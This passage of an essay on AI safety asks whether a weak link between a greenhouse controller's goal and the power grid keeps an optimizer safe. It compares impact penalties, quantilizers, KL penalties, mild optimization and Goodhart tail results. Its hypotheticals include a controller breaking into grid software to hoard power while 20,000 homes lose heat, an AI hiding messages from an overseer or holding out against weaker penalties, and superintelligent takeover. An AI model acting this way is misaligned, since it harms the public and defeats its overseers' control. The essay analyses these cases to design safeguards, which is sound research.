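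Choosing the weight μ is also risky. One could start with μ so large that the AI does nothing, then reduce it until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the AI might do nothing for a million reductions and then jump to dangerous behaviour at the next. For some tasks there may be no safe setting, because any visible success by an AI would affect economic policy and the future of AI development.

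A nearly local goal makes this problem easier, because a weaker path widens the range of safe weights. In an invented example, growing tomatoes normally has an impact of 0.01, and securing the grid by a discreet email adds only 0.0001 and has no other drawback. The controller will grow tomatoes as long as the weight μ is below about 90, because the crop is worth about 0.9. It will send the email only if μ is below 10, because securing the grid is worth 0.001. Any weight between 10 and 90 therefore gives the designer a working greenhouse and an undisturbed grid. If securing the grid were worth 0.1, preventing the email would take a weight above 1,000, and the controller would then leave the greenhouse empty.

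In the blog post *Reduced impact AI: no back channels*, Armstrong describes a scheme that lets an AI have a large effect through one approved channel. A comet is heading for Earth, and people need the AI to supply coordinates for a laser that could destroy it. The AI's utility again runs from 0 to 1. Its penalty depends on whether a hypothetical, smarter version of itself, examining all the data in the world fifty years later, could tell that the AI had been running. The examiner already knows the coordinates the AI sent, so their consequences don't count as evidence, but all other traces do. For a greenhouse, the approved channel would be the settings for heat, light and water, and the controller would incur a penalty for any influence on the grid that didn't pass through them.

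Commenters raised several objections to the scheme. One suggested that the AI could run amok for 49 years and spend the last year putting everything back. Armstrong answered that it would have to recreate human societies with false memories and catch up with light that had already left the solar system. Another suggested that the AI could hide a message for a later AI so well that the examiner couldn't detect it. Armstrong replied that this requires a dangerous later AI, which would be very bad anyway. A third objection was that if people keep lowering the penalty's weight until the AI cooperates, the AI has a reason to refuse until the penalty hardly restrains it. Armstrong thought other methods could block this kind of bargaining across time.

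The most important objection was that the approved channel is itself dangerous, since the AI might aim the laser so that a fragment of the comet hits a city. Armstrong accepted this and said the method ensures only that no other part of the system is unsafe. In the greenhouse, the method would not penalize the power that the lamps draw from the local line, even if the controller deliberately switched them on and off in a pattern that upset the grid. Armstrong also conceded that the method so far differed little from locking the AI in a very good box. A commenter saw one difference, that greater capability would help an AI keep its own impact low but would also help it escape from a box.

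Arbital's *Low impact*, an article on a website about AI alignment, lists general problems with impact penalties. Everything an agent does affects everything else a little, if only through gravity, so a crude penalty might be at its maximum for every action and have no effect on the agent's choice. This could happen late and without warning, when a more capable system starts to model effects it previously ignored. A penalty for changing the world can also lead an agent to cancel changes in perverse ways. In one of the article's examples, an AI cures cancer and then keeps the global death rate constant by other means. A greenhouse controller might similarly prevent an outage on its own line and cause one elsewhere, to keep the region's statistics where they would have been.

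These problems are serious for a designer who relies on the penalty alone to restrain an agent with a lot to gain. If the path is weak, the penalty can be rough, because it only has to outweigh a gain of 0.001. But it still has to increase when the agent interferes. A penalty that is already at its maximum, or that the agent can cancel, adds no deterrent, however weak the path is.

### When the harmless option wins

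The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a broader version of the comparison between gains and drawbacks in a 2025 essay on when AI systems would seek power. He argues that one has to compare an AI's best "rogue" option, an attempt to gain power in ways its designers didn't intend, with its best harmless option, because showing that the AI has *some* incentive to seek power isn't enough. The comparison depends on the chance of success and on how satisfied the AI is with the harmless option, how much it wants what success would bring, how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way, and how much it dislikes failure.

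Carlsmith's example is an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She would have a 50% chance of getting away with about $10 million, but would then have to live on the run under a false name. Whether she tries depends on how much she likes her job, how much she wants the money in those circumstances, whether she minds lying and stealing, and how much she fears being caught.

A nearly local goal affects two of these factors. The greenhouse controller already achieves most of its goal without touching the grid, and a successful attempt would add very little. Even if an attempt used no resources, and failure only reduced the yield to 0.8 instead of killing the crop, a 1% risk of failure would cancel the gain. A thief with $10 million to gain might readily accept the same risk.

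A commenter on an earlier version of this analysis, *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, objected that such AIs would probably place almost no value on their best harmless options, because their values would have almost nothing in common with ours. That worry is reasonable for an AI whose goals nobody chose, but it doesn't apply to a controller that really cares only about this season's yield, since the harmless option gives it nearly all it could want. The objection then becomes a doubt about whether training has produced that goal.

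Carlsmith says the comparison stops being reassuring if a superintelligence could take over the world very easily and in many different ways, as much of the classic writing on AI risk imagines. Such a system would face little risk of failure, and it could probably find a route that avoids whatever it dislikes doing. Even a slight advantage in taking over would then be enough to motivate it. The strict view describes this special case, in which taking over has almost no downsides. Carlsmith thinks it disturbingly plausible that a superintelligence could reach this position, especially if AI capabilities rise very quickly, but not inevitable. In other cases, the incentive to take over depends on the details of the system's options and their downsides.

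### What other people lose

The main objection to relying on a weak path is that the bound limits the agent's gains but not anyone else's losses.

Suppose the region is short of electricity one winter. The controller finds a flaw in the company's software and uses it to reserve power for the greenhouse's line until spring. On the coldest nights, the company has to cut off 20,000 homes to make up the difference. The controller's gain is still 0.001. Subtracting 0.0002 for the few minutes of computing the intrusion takes leaves 0.0008, or eight kilograms of tomatoes, so an exact maximizer would do it.

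The path from the grid to the greenhouse is weak and the controller gains less than δ, so every bound in this case holds. But the harm to the homes depends on what the controller can do to the grid and how many people rely on it, and neither appears in the calculation. Economists see the same pattern in factories that pollute a river to save a little money.

Defenders of the strict view point out that the safety margin also shrinks as agents become more capable. When acting meant a loss of 0.01, the gain could have risen tenfold before the controller had reason to act. At a loss of 0.0002 there is no margin left, even though the greenhouse, the grid and the goal are unchanged. The number of agents matters too. If ten thousand greenhouses run the same controller, each may take a small, apparently harmless step to protect its own supply, and together these steps may destabilize the region.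 Armstrong and Levinstein list the same problem among the known weaknesses of low-impact AI.

Defenders of the weak-path view can reply that a designer can easily outweigh a small gain. The controller will give up the intrusion for anything worth more than 0.001 to it, and the designer knows this limit in advance. If the designer adds a backup generator that covers 95% of outages, for example, securing the grid is worth only 0.00005 to the controller, and an intrusion with a downside of 0.0002 is no longer worthwhile. The generator protects against the same risk as a secure grid, so having it removes most of the reason to secure the grid. Carlsmith's list of safety measures includes this kind of change, which improves the AI's harmless option instead of blocking its harmful ones. A modest risk of detection would also work, as long as the response would reduce the yield. An agent that stood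 to gain half of all possible utility from the grid would need a far stronger deterrent, and the designer might not have one.

Large harms also tend to attract attention. Twenty thousand households without heating will complain, engineers will look for the cause, and the controller has to expect that someone will trace the fault to the greenhouse. The risk of discovery therefore deters the worst plans most. It is a weaker deterrent to harms that are spread thinly or that nobody would connect with a greenhouse, such as slightly higher electricity bills for everyone in the region.

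The reply works for paths the designer knows about, but a generator doesn't protect the water supply, and a penalty for tampering with the grid doesn't deter a forged planning application. Plans that nobody has thought of remain the strict view's best argument. The most useful of these measures against them is a general penalty on outside impact. The penalty can be light because the goal is nearly local, but it can deter only the effects it measures.

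## The view that safety comes from limiting the search

A limit on the controller's search, unlike an impact penalty or a backup generator, applies to every outside plan, including plans nobody has thought of. People who favour such limits agree with the strict view that a weak path does not protect against an exact maximizer. They think the path becomes safe only when the controller stops pursuing the last small gains in yield.

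### Choosing at random from the best plans

The best-known design of this kind is the *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor introduced in 2015 as a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It starts from a *base distribution*, which gives every candidate plan a probability before the quantilizer selects one. MIRI says one option is to weight plans by how likely a person is to carry them out, so the greenhouse's base distribution might describe what experienced growers do.

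The controller ranks these plans by expected yield and keeps the best fraction q of the distribution. It then picks one of the remaining plans at random, without changing their relative probabilities. With q = 1 it imitates growers, and as q approaches 0 its behavior approaches that of a maximizer.

The remaining plans have a combined base probability of q. To make their probabilities add up to 1, the controller divides each by q, while every discarded plan drops to 0. So no plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was. The probability of an event, such as interference with the grid, is the sum over all plans of the plan's probability times the chance that the plan leads to the event. No term in this sum can grow by more than a factor of 1/q, so an event with base probability p has a probability of at most

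p/q.

Suppose that one growing plan in a million involves interfering with the grid. With q = 0.01, the controller interferes with probability at most 0.000001/0.01 = 0.0001, or one in ten thousand. With q = 0.000001, the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing, because every plan the controller keeps could be one that interferes with the grid. The safe setting applies about 6.6 bits of optimization power, and the unsafe one about 20.

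The gain g and the path strength δ don't appear in the bound, so it holds even if the designer has badly underestimated the path. When the path is weak, the probability will usually be far below the bound, because heating and watering affect a plan's rank much more than the grid does.

The same reasoning limits harm to other people, which the bound on the agent's own gain could not do. If growers' ordinary plans cut off 0.001 homes per season on average, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 cuts off at most 0.1 on average, and the designer doesn't need to know which plans are harmful. Taylor also proved that no other rule with this guarantee achieves a higher expected utility. Any such rule can give each plan at most 1/q times its base probability, because that plan might be the harmful one. Expected utility is therefore highest when the highest-ranked plans get the maximum probability allowed.

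Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examined when quantilization gives the best available guarantee. It does so if the utility function leaves out harms but no large benefits, as with a greenhouse controller that ignores blackouts. If the function might leave out both unlimited harms and unlimited benefits, only pure imitation has any guarantee. Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. In one, a hopping robot was rewarded for leaning forward instead of moving forward, and the ordinary optimizer leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers achieved more of the true goal than optimizers on all three tasks. Compared with imitation, they did clearly better on the hopping task, with q = 0.01, and somewhat worse on the other two.

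### Penalizing departures from the base distribution

A quantilizer has a sharp cutoff. A smoother method lets the controller choose any distribution over plans but subtracts a penalty for departing from the base distribution. The penalty is usually T times the *KL divergence*. This is the average logarithm of the ratio between a plan's probability under the chosen distribution and its probability under the base distribution, with plans drawn from the chosen distribution. Developers commonly use this penalty when they train language models with rewards.

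At the optimum, moving a little probability from one plan to another brings no net gain. This happens when a plan with base probability b and utility u has a new probability proportional to

b × exp(u/T).

If one plan is better than another by g, its odds relative to the other therefore rise by a factor of exp(g/T), where a larger T means a softer choice. In the greenhouse example, securing the grid adds 0.001. With T = 0.01, the factor is exp(0.1), a rise of about 10%, so a plan that started with a one-in-a-million chance of being chosen stays close to that. With T = 0.0001, the factor is exp(10), or about 22,000, and the same plan's chance reaches about 2%.

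| T | Rise in odds for a gain of 0.001 | Rise in odds for a gain of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.01 times | 2.7 times |
| 0.01 | 1.1 times | 22,000 times |
| 0.001 | 2.7 times | about 10⁴³ times |
| 0.0001 | 22,000 times | more than 10⁴⁰⁰ times |

A nearly local goal helps a lot here. At T = 0.01 the controller strongly favors a plan that waters the crop properly over one that wastes a tenth of it, but whether a plan secures the grid has little effect on its choice. Because the gain from interfering can't exceed δ, which is 0.002, it can raise the odds of interfering by at most a factor of exp(0.2), or about 22%. If securing the grid were worth as much as good watering, no value of T would make the controller strongly favor good watering while keeping the grid's effect on its choice small.

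Softness also limits the damage when the utility function itself is wrong. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) give the example of a railway agent that sets two switches. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and, for a collision, 0. The agent agrees about the first three but values the collision at 1. Suppose the base distribution gives the collision a probability of one in a million and splits the rest equally among the other settings. With T = 0.1 the agent causes a collision about seven times in a million, and with T = 0.01 about 6% of the time. As T approaches 0, the probability of a collision approaches 1. Cross and colleagues proved for a broad class of worlds that any test of an agent's values will pass some value function with this kind of flaw, unless the test demands perfect agreement almost everywhere. They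 conclude that designers should limit optimization pressure instead of relying on training alone, though they don't estimate how often training would produce such a flaw.

### Mild, bounded and narrow agents

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, calls his broader aim *mild optimization*. *Soft optimizer* gives the example of an AI that paints one car pink and then stops, because it isn't driven to improve the twentieth decimal place of its score. He sees this as a complement to an impact penalty. An agent that minimizes its impact as hard as it can will find any flaw in how its designers measure impact, and a milder agent is less likely to.

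Yudkowsky later included the idea in a list of design principles for a piece of fiction. *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* describes them as principles for a "Bounded Thing" that carries out a single task without destroying the world. The full list, in *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*, comes from an imaginary society that has worked out how to build such a machine but thinks it unwise to do so except in an emergency.

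One principle is that the system looks for an adequate solution rather than the best one, and stops once it has found one. A greenhouse controller that accepts any plan with an expected yield of at least 0.85 would normally stop at an ordinary schedule for heat and water. It would have no reason to keep looking for a way to raise the yield from 0.899 to 0.9. The principle has to apply to every part of the system. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* warns that a single subprocess that tries to improve memory efficiency "as far as possible" could undo the limit.

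Robot engineers have a practical version of the same rule. *The Irrational Machine* (2025) describes planners that keep switching to routes less than 1% better and so delay setting out. It suggests replanning only when the improvement exceeds a threshold and outweighs the loss from switching. With a threshold of 0.005, the greenhouse controller would never change its plan for the sake of the grid alone. It might still do so for fifty small outside improvements combined, so the threshold has to be low enough to permit useful changes and high enough to exclude all fifty together.

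Another principle is to keep utilities and probabilities within narrow ranges. Utility should run from 0 to 1, and the system's everyday work should cover most of that range, so that no exotic disaster scores far below an ordinary bad result. The system should also ignore possibilities less likely than about one in a million. If a possibility below this threshold still seems important enough to change the plan, the system should raise an error instead of acting on it.

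This would remove countless very faint reasons to act, such as a one-in-a-billion chance that a distant official will one day close the greenhouse. But a serious outage has a probability of 0.002 per season, two thousand times the floor, so the controller would still take it into account. The result also depends on how the controller groups events, which a designer would have to decide. If a 150-day season is divided into hours, the chance of an outage in any particular hour is about 0.00000056, which is below the floor. The floor also does nothing about a path that is certain but slight, such as a steady voltage improvement that adds 0.001 to the yield. The controller needs to be mild as well to handle such paths.

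*Domaining*, another principle on the list, limits what the system reasons about. The system should work out only what it needs for the task and search within one field at a time, because Yudkowsky thinks many of the dangers come from reasoning across fields. A controller could treat outages as bad weather, with a fixed probability and no cause. It could still decide when to start the backup heater, but its model would contain nothing about substations, their software or the people who run them, so its search would contain no plan for influencing them. The controller's decisions might still affect the grid, but the arrow for that effect in the causal diagram would be missing from the controller's own model. The protection would fail if the controller learned about the grid some other way, for example while studying electricity prices to save money.

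Some recent designs use soft optimization from the start. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes an AI that is more likely to choose better actions but never certain to choose the best one, to avoid the risks of over-optimization. The AI's goal is to increase human power, which is not at all local, so the design relies on soft optimization without the added protection of a weak causal link to the outside world.

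### Whether the ordinary plans are safe

The p/q bound scales with the harm already in the base distribution. If growers already do some harm on average, for instance through pesticide runoff, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 might do up to a hundred times as much. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the method to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple, and asks how we would get a trustworthy heap.

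A base distribution that treats all possibilities as equally likely is not enough to make a limited search safe. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends results about power-seeking maximizers to agents that satisfice, choose by softmax or quantilize from a uniform base. If most of the outcomes an agent can reach require first gaining a position of power, most goals still lead such agents towards that position, because a random choice among good outcomes will usually pick one that requires it.

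Imitating people is less safe than it seems, because an imitation is only a prediction of what people would do. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) found that a careful predictor in an unfamiliar situation can't rule out simple actions that the people it imitates would never take. It therefore gives each of these actions some probability, and an agent that optimizes within a KL limit can find them and make them much more likely. The agent could behave normally until something new happened and then switch. Cohen and colleagues proved that for an idealized predictor, more training data barely helps, because simple unprecedented events keep occurring.

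Cohen and colleagues tested the idea on Mixtral, an open language model, which they trained to play a teacher and rewarded when the student's replies had a positive tone. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. When the KL divergence from the base model was limited to 20 nats over the whole conversation (a nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits), the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student said nothing back. With a limit of 10 nats, it did this less reliably. A 10-nat limit still allows the teacher to always do something that the base model would do in only one of about 22,000 (exp(10)) conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep silent after a student wrote "I didn't want to bother you." The trained teacher moved much further from real human behaviour than from the base model's imitation of it.

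In the greenhouse, making a one-in-a-million plan certain takes 13.8 nats, so a limit of 20 nats would permit it but a limit of 10 would not. Limiting the total variation distance would be worse. With a limit of 0.01, the controller could move 1% of its probability to the best plan, which would make a one-in-a-million plan ten thousand times likelier. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could make it at most a hundred times likelier.

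They propose a more pessimistic imitator, which considers every model of the grower that still fits the evidence and gives each action the *lowest* probability that any of them gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the agent asks a person for help with the remainder. If one of the models is correct, a KL limit based on this imitator is at least as strict as one based on the real grower, so an action that growers never take stays at probability zero. The agent needs less help over time, but nobody yet knows how to build a practical version. A greenhouse designer can more easily write the base distribution by hand, as a list of permitted settings for heat, light and water. That would be impossible for a general assistant, but growing tomatoes requires few kinds of action.

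Bounding utility, as with a yield between 0 and 1, also prevents one failure of the KL penalty. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) discusses rewards with no upper limit and frequent extreme values. With these, an agent can gain an enormous reward while staying very close to the base distribution.

### When repeated choices add up

The p/q bound applies to a single choice. A quantilizer that interferes with the grid at most once in ten thousand seasons is fairly safe in one greenhouse, but ten thousand greenhouses running it could produce one case of interference per season on average.

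Related choices within a season are more dangerous, because their factors multiply. Suppose the controller decides every minute whether to switch the lamps on or off, and that growers do each half the time. A particular pattern of twenty settings that upsets the local grid has a base probability of 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. If the controller quantilizes each setting separately with q = 0.5, it can double the probability of the setting it prefers each time. Over twenty minutes, it can raise the probability of the whole pattern by a factor of 2²⁰, which makes the pattern certain even though each choice is ordinary on its own. MIRI lists repeated games among the known weaknesses of quantilizers.

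The remedy is to quantilize once, over plans for the whole season. Each plan can include rules for responding to events, such as starting a heater when the temperature falls, so the controller can still adapt. The bound then applies to the entire pattern. Such plans are harder to generate and compare than single settings, and the designer needs a base distribution over complete seasons. The experiments with the silent teacher support the same approach. When Cohen and colleagues lengthened the conversation but kept the total KL limit fixed, the teacher was silent for at least as large a share of the time, because the switch to silence counted toward the limit only once. They recommend that developers watch the total divergence rather than the average per word.

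### Satisficers that build maximizers

A *satisficer* accepts any plan that reaches a set level of expected utility, but extreme plans reach it too. If the greenhouse controller needs a yield of 0.85, handing the job to an exact maximizer would give at least 0.899 and might take less effort than working out a schedule. *soft optimizer* describes satisficing as consistent but not stable, since its criterion accepts both remaining a satisficer and becoming a maximizer.

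Quantilizing partly protects against the controller building a maximizer. If growers almost never build maximizers, doing so has a tiny base probability, and the p/q bound keeps the quantilizer's probability of doing it small. But *Embedded Agency* points out that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its own method when it improves itself or builds another agent, so the protection depends on how rare delegation is. If one grower in 200 would hand over the greenhouse to powerful optimizing software, p is 0.005, and with q = 0.01 the bound is 0.5. As more growers delegate decisions to software, the protection weakens, even though nothing in the controller has changed. The designer can still exclude delegation from the base distribution altogether.

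Another answer is to give the agent a target it can overshoot. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) describes agents that aim for a range of expected results, such as a yield between 0.84 and 0.86. Before each action, the agent works out which results would still be reachable afterwards and adjusts its target range to fit. An exact maximizer would produce 0.899 or more, so an agent that built one would overshoot the target. Securing the grid would raise the expected yield, which is already within the target range. The agent could still use an outside plan and grow fewer tomatoes to compensate, but the target removes its reason to prefer such a plan.

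### Work that needs a strong search

Limits on search also limit what an agent can achieve. A quantilizer trained on growers' plans can pick a very good plan for a growing season, but one trained on oncologists' plans probably won't cure cancer, because almost none of the plans it draws from would. Cohen and colleagues say their approach offers a route to decent superhuman performance but "no roadmap to A+ performance".

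Developers already face this tradeoff. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that staying close to a weak base policy limits performance, while relaxing the penalty lets the agent exploit errors in its reward. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) criticizes the KL penalty for the same reason. It proposes steering training towards policies whose reward changes little when the policy changes slightly, on the grounds that the reward is more accurate there. That might permit more learning, but it addresses errors in the reward, and the greenhouse controller's extra 0.001 isn't an error, because a secure grid does improve the expected yield.

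*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the most direct defence of limited search. The paper considers agents that pursue a fixed but imperfect goal defined only by outcomes. Under its conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe and extreme competence leads to catastrophe, but limiting capability by the right amount prevents the catastrophe and produces valuable results. One example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. If it acted at random, it could hardly get a code change accepted, let alone cause a lasting blackout.

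The right amount of search depends on the task, and a designer may not be able to find it safely. *Embedded Agency* describes the strength of a quantilizer as a knob that seems to improve performance as one turns it, until the system fails, possibly without warning. A commercial greenhouse grower soon has little reason to keep turning it. If the top 1% of ordinary plans already yield 0.89, even a perfect search could add only 0.01, and at most a tenth of that would come from the grid. A designer who wants a cure for cancer has far more to lose by stopping early.

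## Does a stronger search favour weak outside paths?

How early a designer has to stop depends on how quickly the search shifts towards outside plans as it gets stronger. On the strict view, enough optimization power will always lead the controller to the grid, and weakening the path only delays this. A toy model invented to test this claim suggests that it holds for some kinds of task but not others.

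The controller draws n candidate plans at random from its base distribution and carries out the one with the highest utility. A share p of the plans in that distribution use the grid. Their utilities are distributed like those of ordinary plans, plus a fixed gain g. With p = 0.001 and a single candidate, the controller uses the grid one time in a thousand. For larger n, how often it uses the grid depends heavily on how the utilities of ordinary plans are distributed.

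### When ordinary plans reach a ceiling

Suppose the utilities of ordinary plans are spread evenly from 0 to 1, where 1 now stands for the best result that growing alone can achieve. Grid plans are then spread evenly from g to 1 + g. Only they can score above 1, and a share g of them do. A random candidate therefore beats every possible ordinary plan with probability p × g, and the controller probably finds one once n is near

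1/(pg).

With p = g = 0.001, that is a million plans, or about 20 bits.

| Candidates (n) | Bits | Chance that the chosen plan uses the grid |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.2% |
| 10,000 | 13 | 1.1% |
| 100,000 | 17 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 23 | over 99.9% |

The safety margin in bits is log₂(1/p) + log₂(1/g). The rarity of grid plans and the weakness of the path each contribute 10 of the 20 bits. The p/q bound on quantilizers reflects only the rarity, so a weak path does provide some safety beyond that bound. But weakening the path adds little safety for the effort, because a path ten times weaker adds only 3.3 bits, and an operator cancels that gain by searching ten times as many plans.

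The margin also depends on how many ordinary plans score close to the ceiling. *Best-of-Tails* (2026), a paper on choosing among a language model's answers, describes bounded scores by how densely candidates cluster near the maximum. In the greenhouse, suppose the share of ordinary plans within a distance x of the ceiling is x to the power a. The search then starts to favour plans that use the grid near n = 1/(p × gᵃ) candidates. If near-perfect plans are rare, with a = 2, the switch takes a billion candidates, or 30 bits. If they are common, with a = 1/2, it takes about 32,000, or 15 bits.

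In the extreme case, many ordinary plans reach the ceiling exactly. Any grid plan that would have reached the ceiling without help then beats them all. If a tenth of ordinary plans reach it, the search starts to favour grid plans at about 10,000 candidates, *however small g is*. This happens with easy tasks, such as the pass-or-fail goal of a yield of at least 0.8. Bostrom's argument about finite goals relies on the same effect.

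The designer loses little by stopping the search early. In the evenly spread case, the best of a thousand ordinary plans is on average 0.001 below the ceiling, and the controller still leaves the grid alone 99.8% of the time.

### When better ordinary plans keep turning up

Now suppose utilities follow a normal distribution, which has no upper limit. The grid adds a tenth of a standard deviation, which would be 0.001 if ordinary yields had a standard deviation of 0.01.

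If a plan scores s standard deviations above the average, its odds of using the grid are exp(gs − g²/2) times those in the base distribution, with g also in standard deviations. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) gives a standard approximation for the highest of n normal draws. By that approximation, the best of a million plans scores about 4.8 standard deviations above the average, which raises the odds of using the grid about 1.6-fold, and the best of a trillion scores about 7, which raises them about 2-fold. If one plan in a thousand uses the grid, the controller still leaves it alone about 998 times in 1,000 after searching a trillion plans. Even odds would require a plan 69 standard deviations above the average, which takes about 10¹⁰⁴⁰ candidates, or roughly 3,450 bits.

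In an exponential distribution, plans become rarer by the same proportion with each step up in utility. Once there are more than a few candidates, a gain of g multiplies the odds by exp(g/m), where m is the average utility, and searching further does not change the odds. A gain of a tenth of a standard deviation raises them by about 10%. The KL penalty produces the same factor with T in place of m.

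If plan quality follows a power law, very good plans are rare but can be far better than the rest. The best of n candidates then tends to lead the runner-up by so much that a small fixed gain seldom changes which plan wins, and it does so even less often as n grows.

| Distribution of ordinary utilities | Rise in the odds of using the grid, 1,000 plans | One million plans | One trillion plans |
|---|---|---|---|
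| Uniform | 30 times | the grid is almost certain | the grid is almost certain |
| Normal | 1.4 times | 1.6 times | 2.0 times |
| Exponential | 1.1 times | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |
| Power law (a plan exceeds u with probability 1/u³) | 1.03 times | 1.003 times | 1.00003 times |

The gain is a tenth of a standard deviation in every row, and p is 0.001.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves the general result behind the last three rows. It studies systems that generate many answers and return the one with the highest score, where the score is the answer's true quality plus a random error. If errors are normally distributed, an extreme score almost guarantees the highest quality. If they are exponential, it raises the odds of high quality by a fixed factor, and if they follow a power law, it provides no information about quality. The greenhouse model has the same mathematics,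 with the grid's gain in place of quality and the ordinary yield in place of error. The same conditions that make a high-scoring answer more likely to be good therefore make a high-scoring plan more likely to interfere with the grid.

A stronger search favours weaker outside paths when good inside options run out. While the search keeps finding better growing plans, much larger differences between plans outweigh the small effect of a weak path.

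But a season's yield has a ceiling, so the normal, exponential and power-law cases can describe only part of the search. If ordinary plans average 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.02, the limit of 0.899 is about five standard deviations above the average, and a search of a few million plans will reach it. Beyond that point, the controller is in much the same position as in the uniform case.

A designer can't detect this change with a smaller test. Gui and colleagues show that the best of n candidates depends almost entirely on the top 1/n of the distribution, so testing a thousand plans reveals almost nothing about the top millionth. They recommend never extrapolating a rising trend beyond the number of candidates tested.

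### When a few outside plans gain a lot

So far, every grid plan in the model has had the same gain. In reality, most attempts to influence the grid might achieve nothing, while a few achieve a great deal.

A stronger search can favour plans that use the grid, even if they score worse on average, because their scores vary more. Yano and colleagues show that when two groups of candidates have normally distributed scores, the group with the wider spread eventually supplies the winner as the number of candidates grows, whichever group has the higher average. Suppose grid plans score half a standard deviation below ordinary ones on average, but their scores vary one and a half times as much. If one plan in a thousand uses the grid, the best of a thousand plans will use it less than 1% of the time, but the best of around ten million will use it close to half the time. Yano and colleagues found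 a similar pattern when they scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more.

The effect is much stronger for heavy-tailed distributions, in which the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Researchers have studied these distributions in connection with Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

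*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies a score U = V + X, where V is what people want and X is an error. For the greenhouse, let V be the part of the yield that comes from growing and X the part from outside. The controller counts both as real yield, so the theorems describe where a highly selected yield comes from.

In one theorem, V and X are independent, V has a finite average, and X has a heavy tail that is sufficiently heavier than V's. As one selects for higher totals, the average of V among the selected plans returns to its average among all plans. A controller that searched this hard would end up with growing plans no better than random ones, because it would have selected entirely for outside gains. If X has a sufficiently light tail and V has no upper limit, the average of V among the selected plans instead increases without limit. Kwa and colleagues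 call the bad case "catastrophic" because selection no longer improves V, although it doesn't make V worse than average. In a comment on their earlier blog post, *when is goodhart catastrophic*, they explain that they assumed independence to show that bad outcomes are possible even when V and X are independent.

A KL penalty may not stop a stronger search from favouring weak outside paths. Suppose the chance that an outside gain exceeds x is 1/x³, so gains above 1,000 have a probability of one in a billion. Raising that probability to one in a thousand adds at least 1 to the average gain but increases the KL divergence by only about 0.013 nats. Raising the probability of gains above a million to one in a million also adds at least 1, but increases the divergence by only about 0.00003 nats. Kwa and colleagues proved that a heavy tail allows an arbitrarily high average gain with an arbitrarily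 small KL divergence. This result doesn't require independence.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) comes closer to the greenhouse by giving the goal an upper limit. Its measure is also the goal plus a discrepancy, and all but one of its theorems assume that the two are independent. If the goal is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the discrepancy is exponential, selecting for a higher measure improves the goal at first and then has no further effect. With a power-law discrepancy, the goal improves and then falls back to the average for an unselected plan. If the goal also follows a power law, the outcome depends on which tail is heavier.

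They suggest a rough limit for the power-law discrepancy. If its standard deviation is a fraction ε of the goal's, selecting a smaller share of candidates than the top ε can be counterproductive. For a correlation of 0.99 between measure and goal, the limit is the top 14%, or less than 3 bits of selection. If outside gains varied a hundredth as much as the quality of growing plans, the limit would be the top 1%, or 6.6 bits.

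These power laws have no upper limit, but a yield does, and Kwa and colleagues note that bounding the reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart. In the greenhouse, the bound helps only if it is tight. Suppose ordinary yields are normally distributed, with an average of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.01, and one plan in a thousand uses the grid. If the grid gave a fixed gain of 0.001, the controller would choose a grid plan about 0.16% of the time when it searched a million candidates. Suppose instead that the gain exceeds x with probability 0.0001/x, from a minimum of 0.0001 up to a limit of 0.15. The average gain is then only about 0.0008, but with a million candidates the controller chooses a grid plan almost nine times in ten.

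Such a path is weak only on average, since its δ is at least 0.15. If δ were 0.002, the odds of using the grid would rise by a factor of at most about 2.6 with a million candidates, no matter how heavy the tail is below that limit.

There is little direct evidence about how outside gains are distributed in practice. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which score a language model's answers, and found that the scores were mostly consistent with light tails. Gui and colleagues tested 65 combinations of reward model and task, and in six, all involving code, the top-scoring eighth of answers was worse than average. Both studies measured scoring errors, which may be distributed quite differently from the gains a controller could get by influencing a grid. Kwa and colleagues point out that financial returns are heavy-tailed, which matters for any plan that involves trading electricity.

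*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, a later paper, qualifies the theorems. It finds that when rewards have heavy tails that are lighter than a power law, choosing the best of n samples is safer than optimizing with a KL penalty. The expected reward of the chosen sample then grows no faster than a power of log n.

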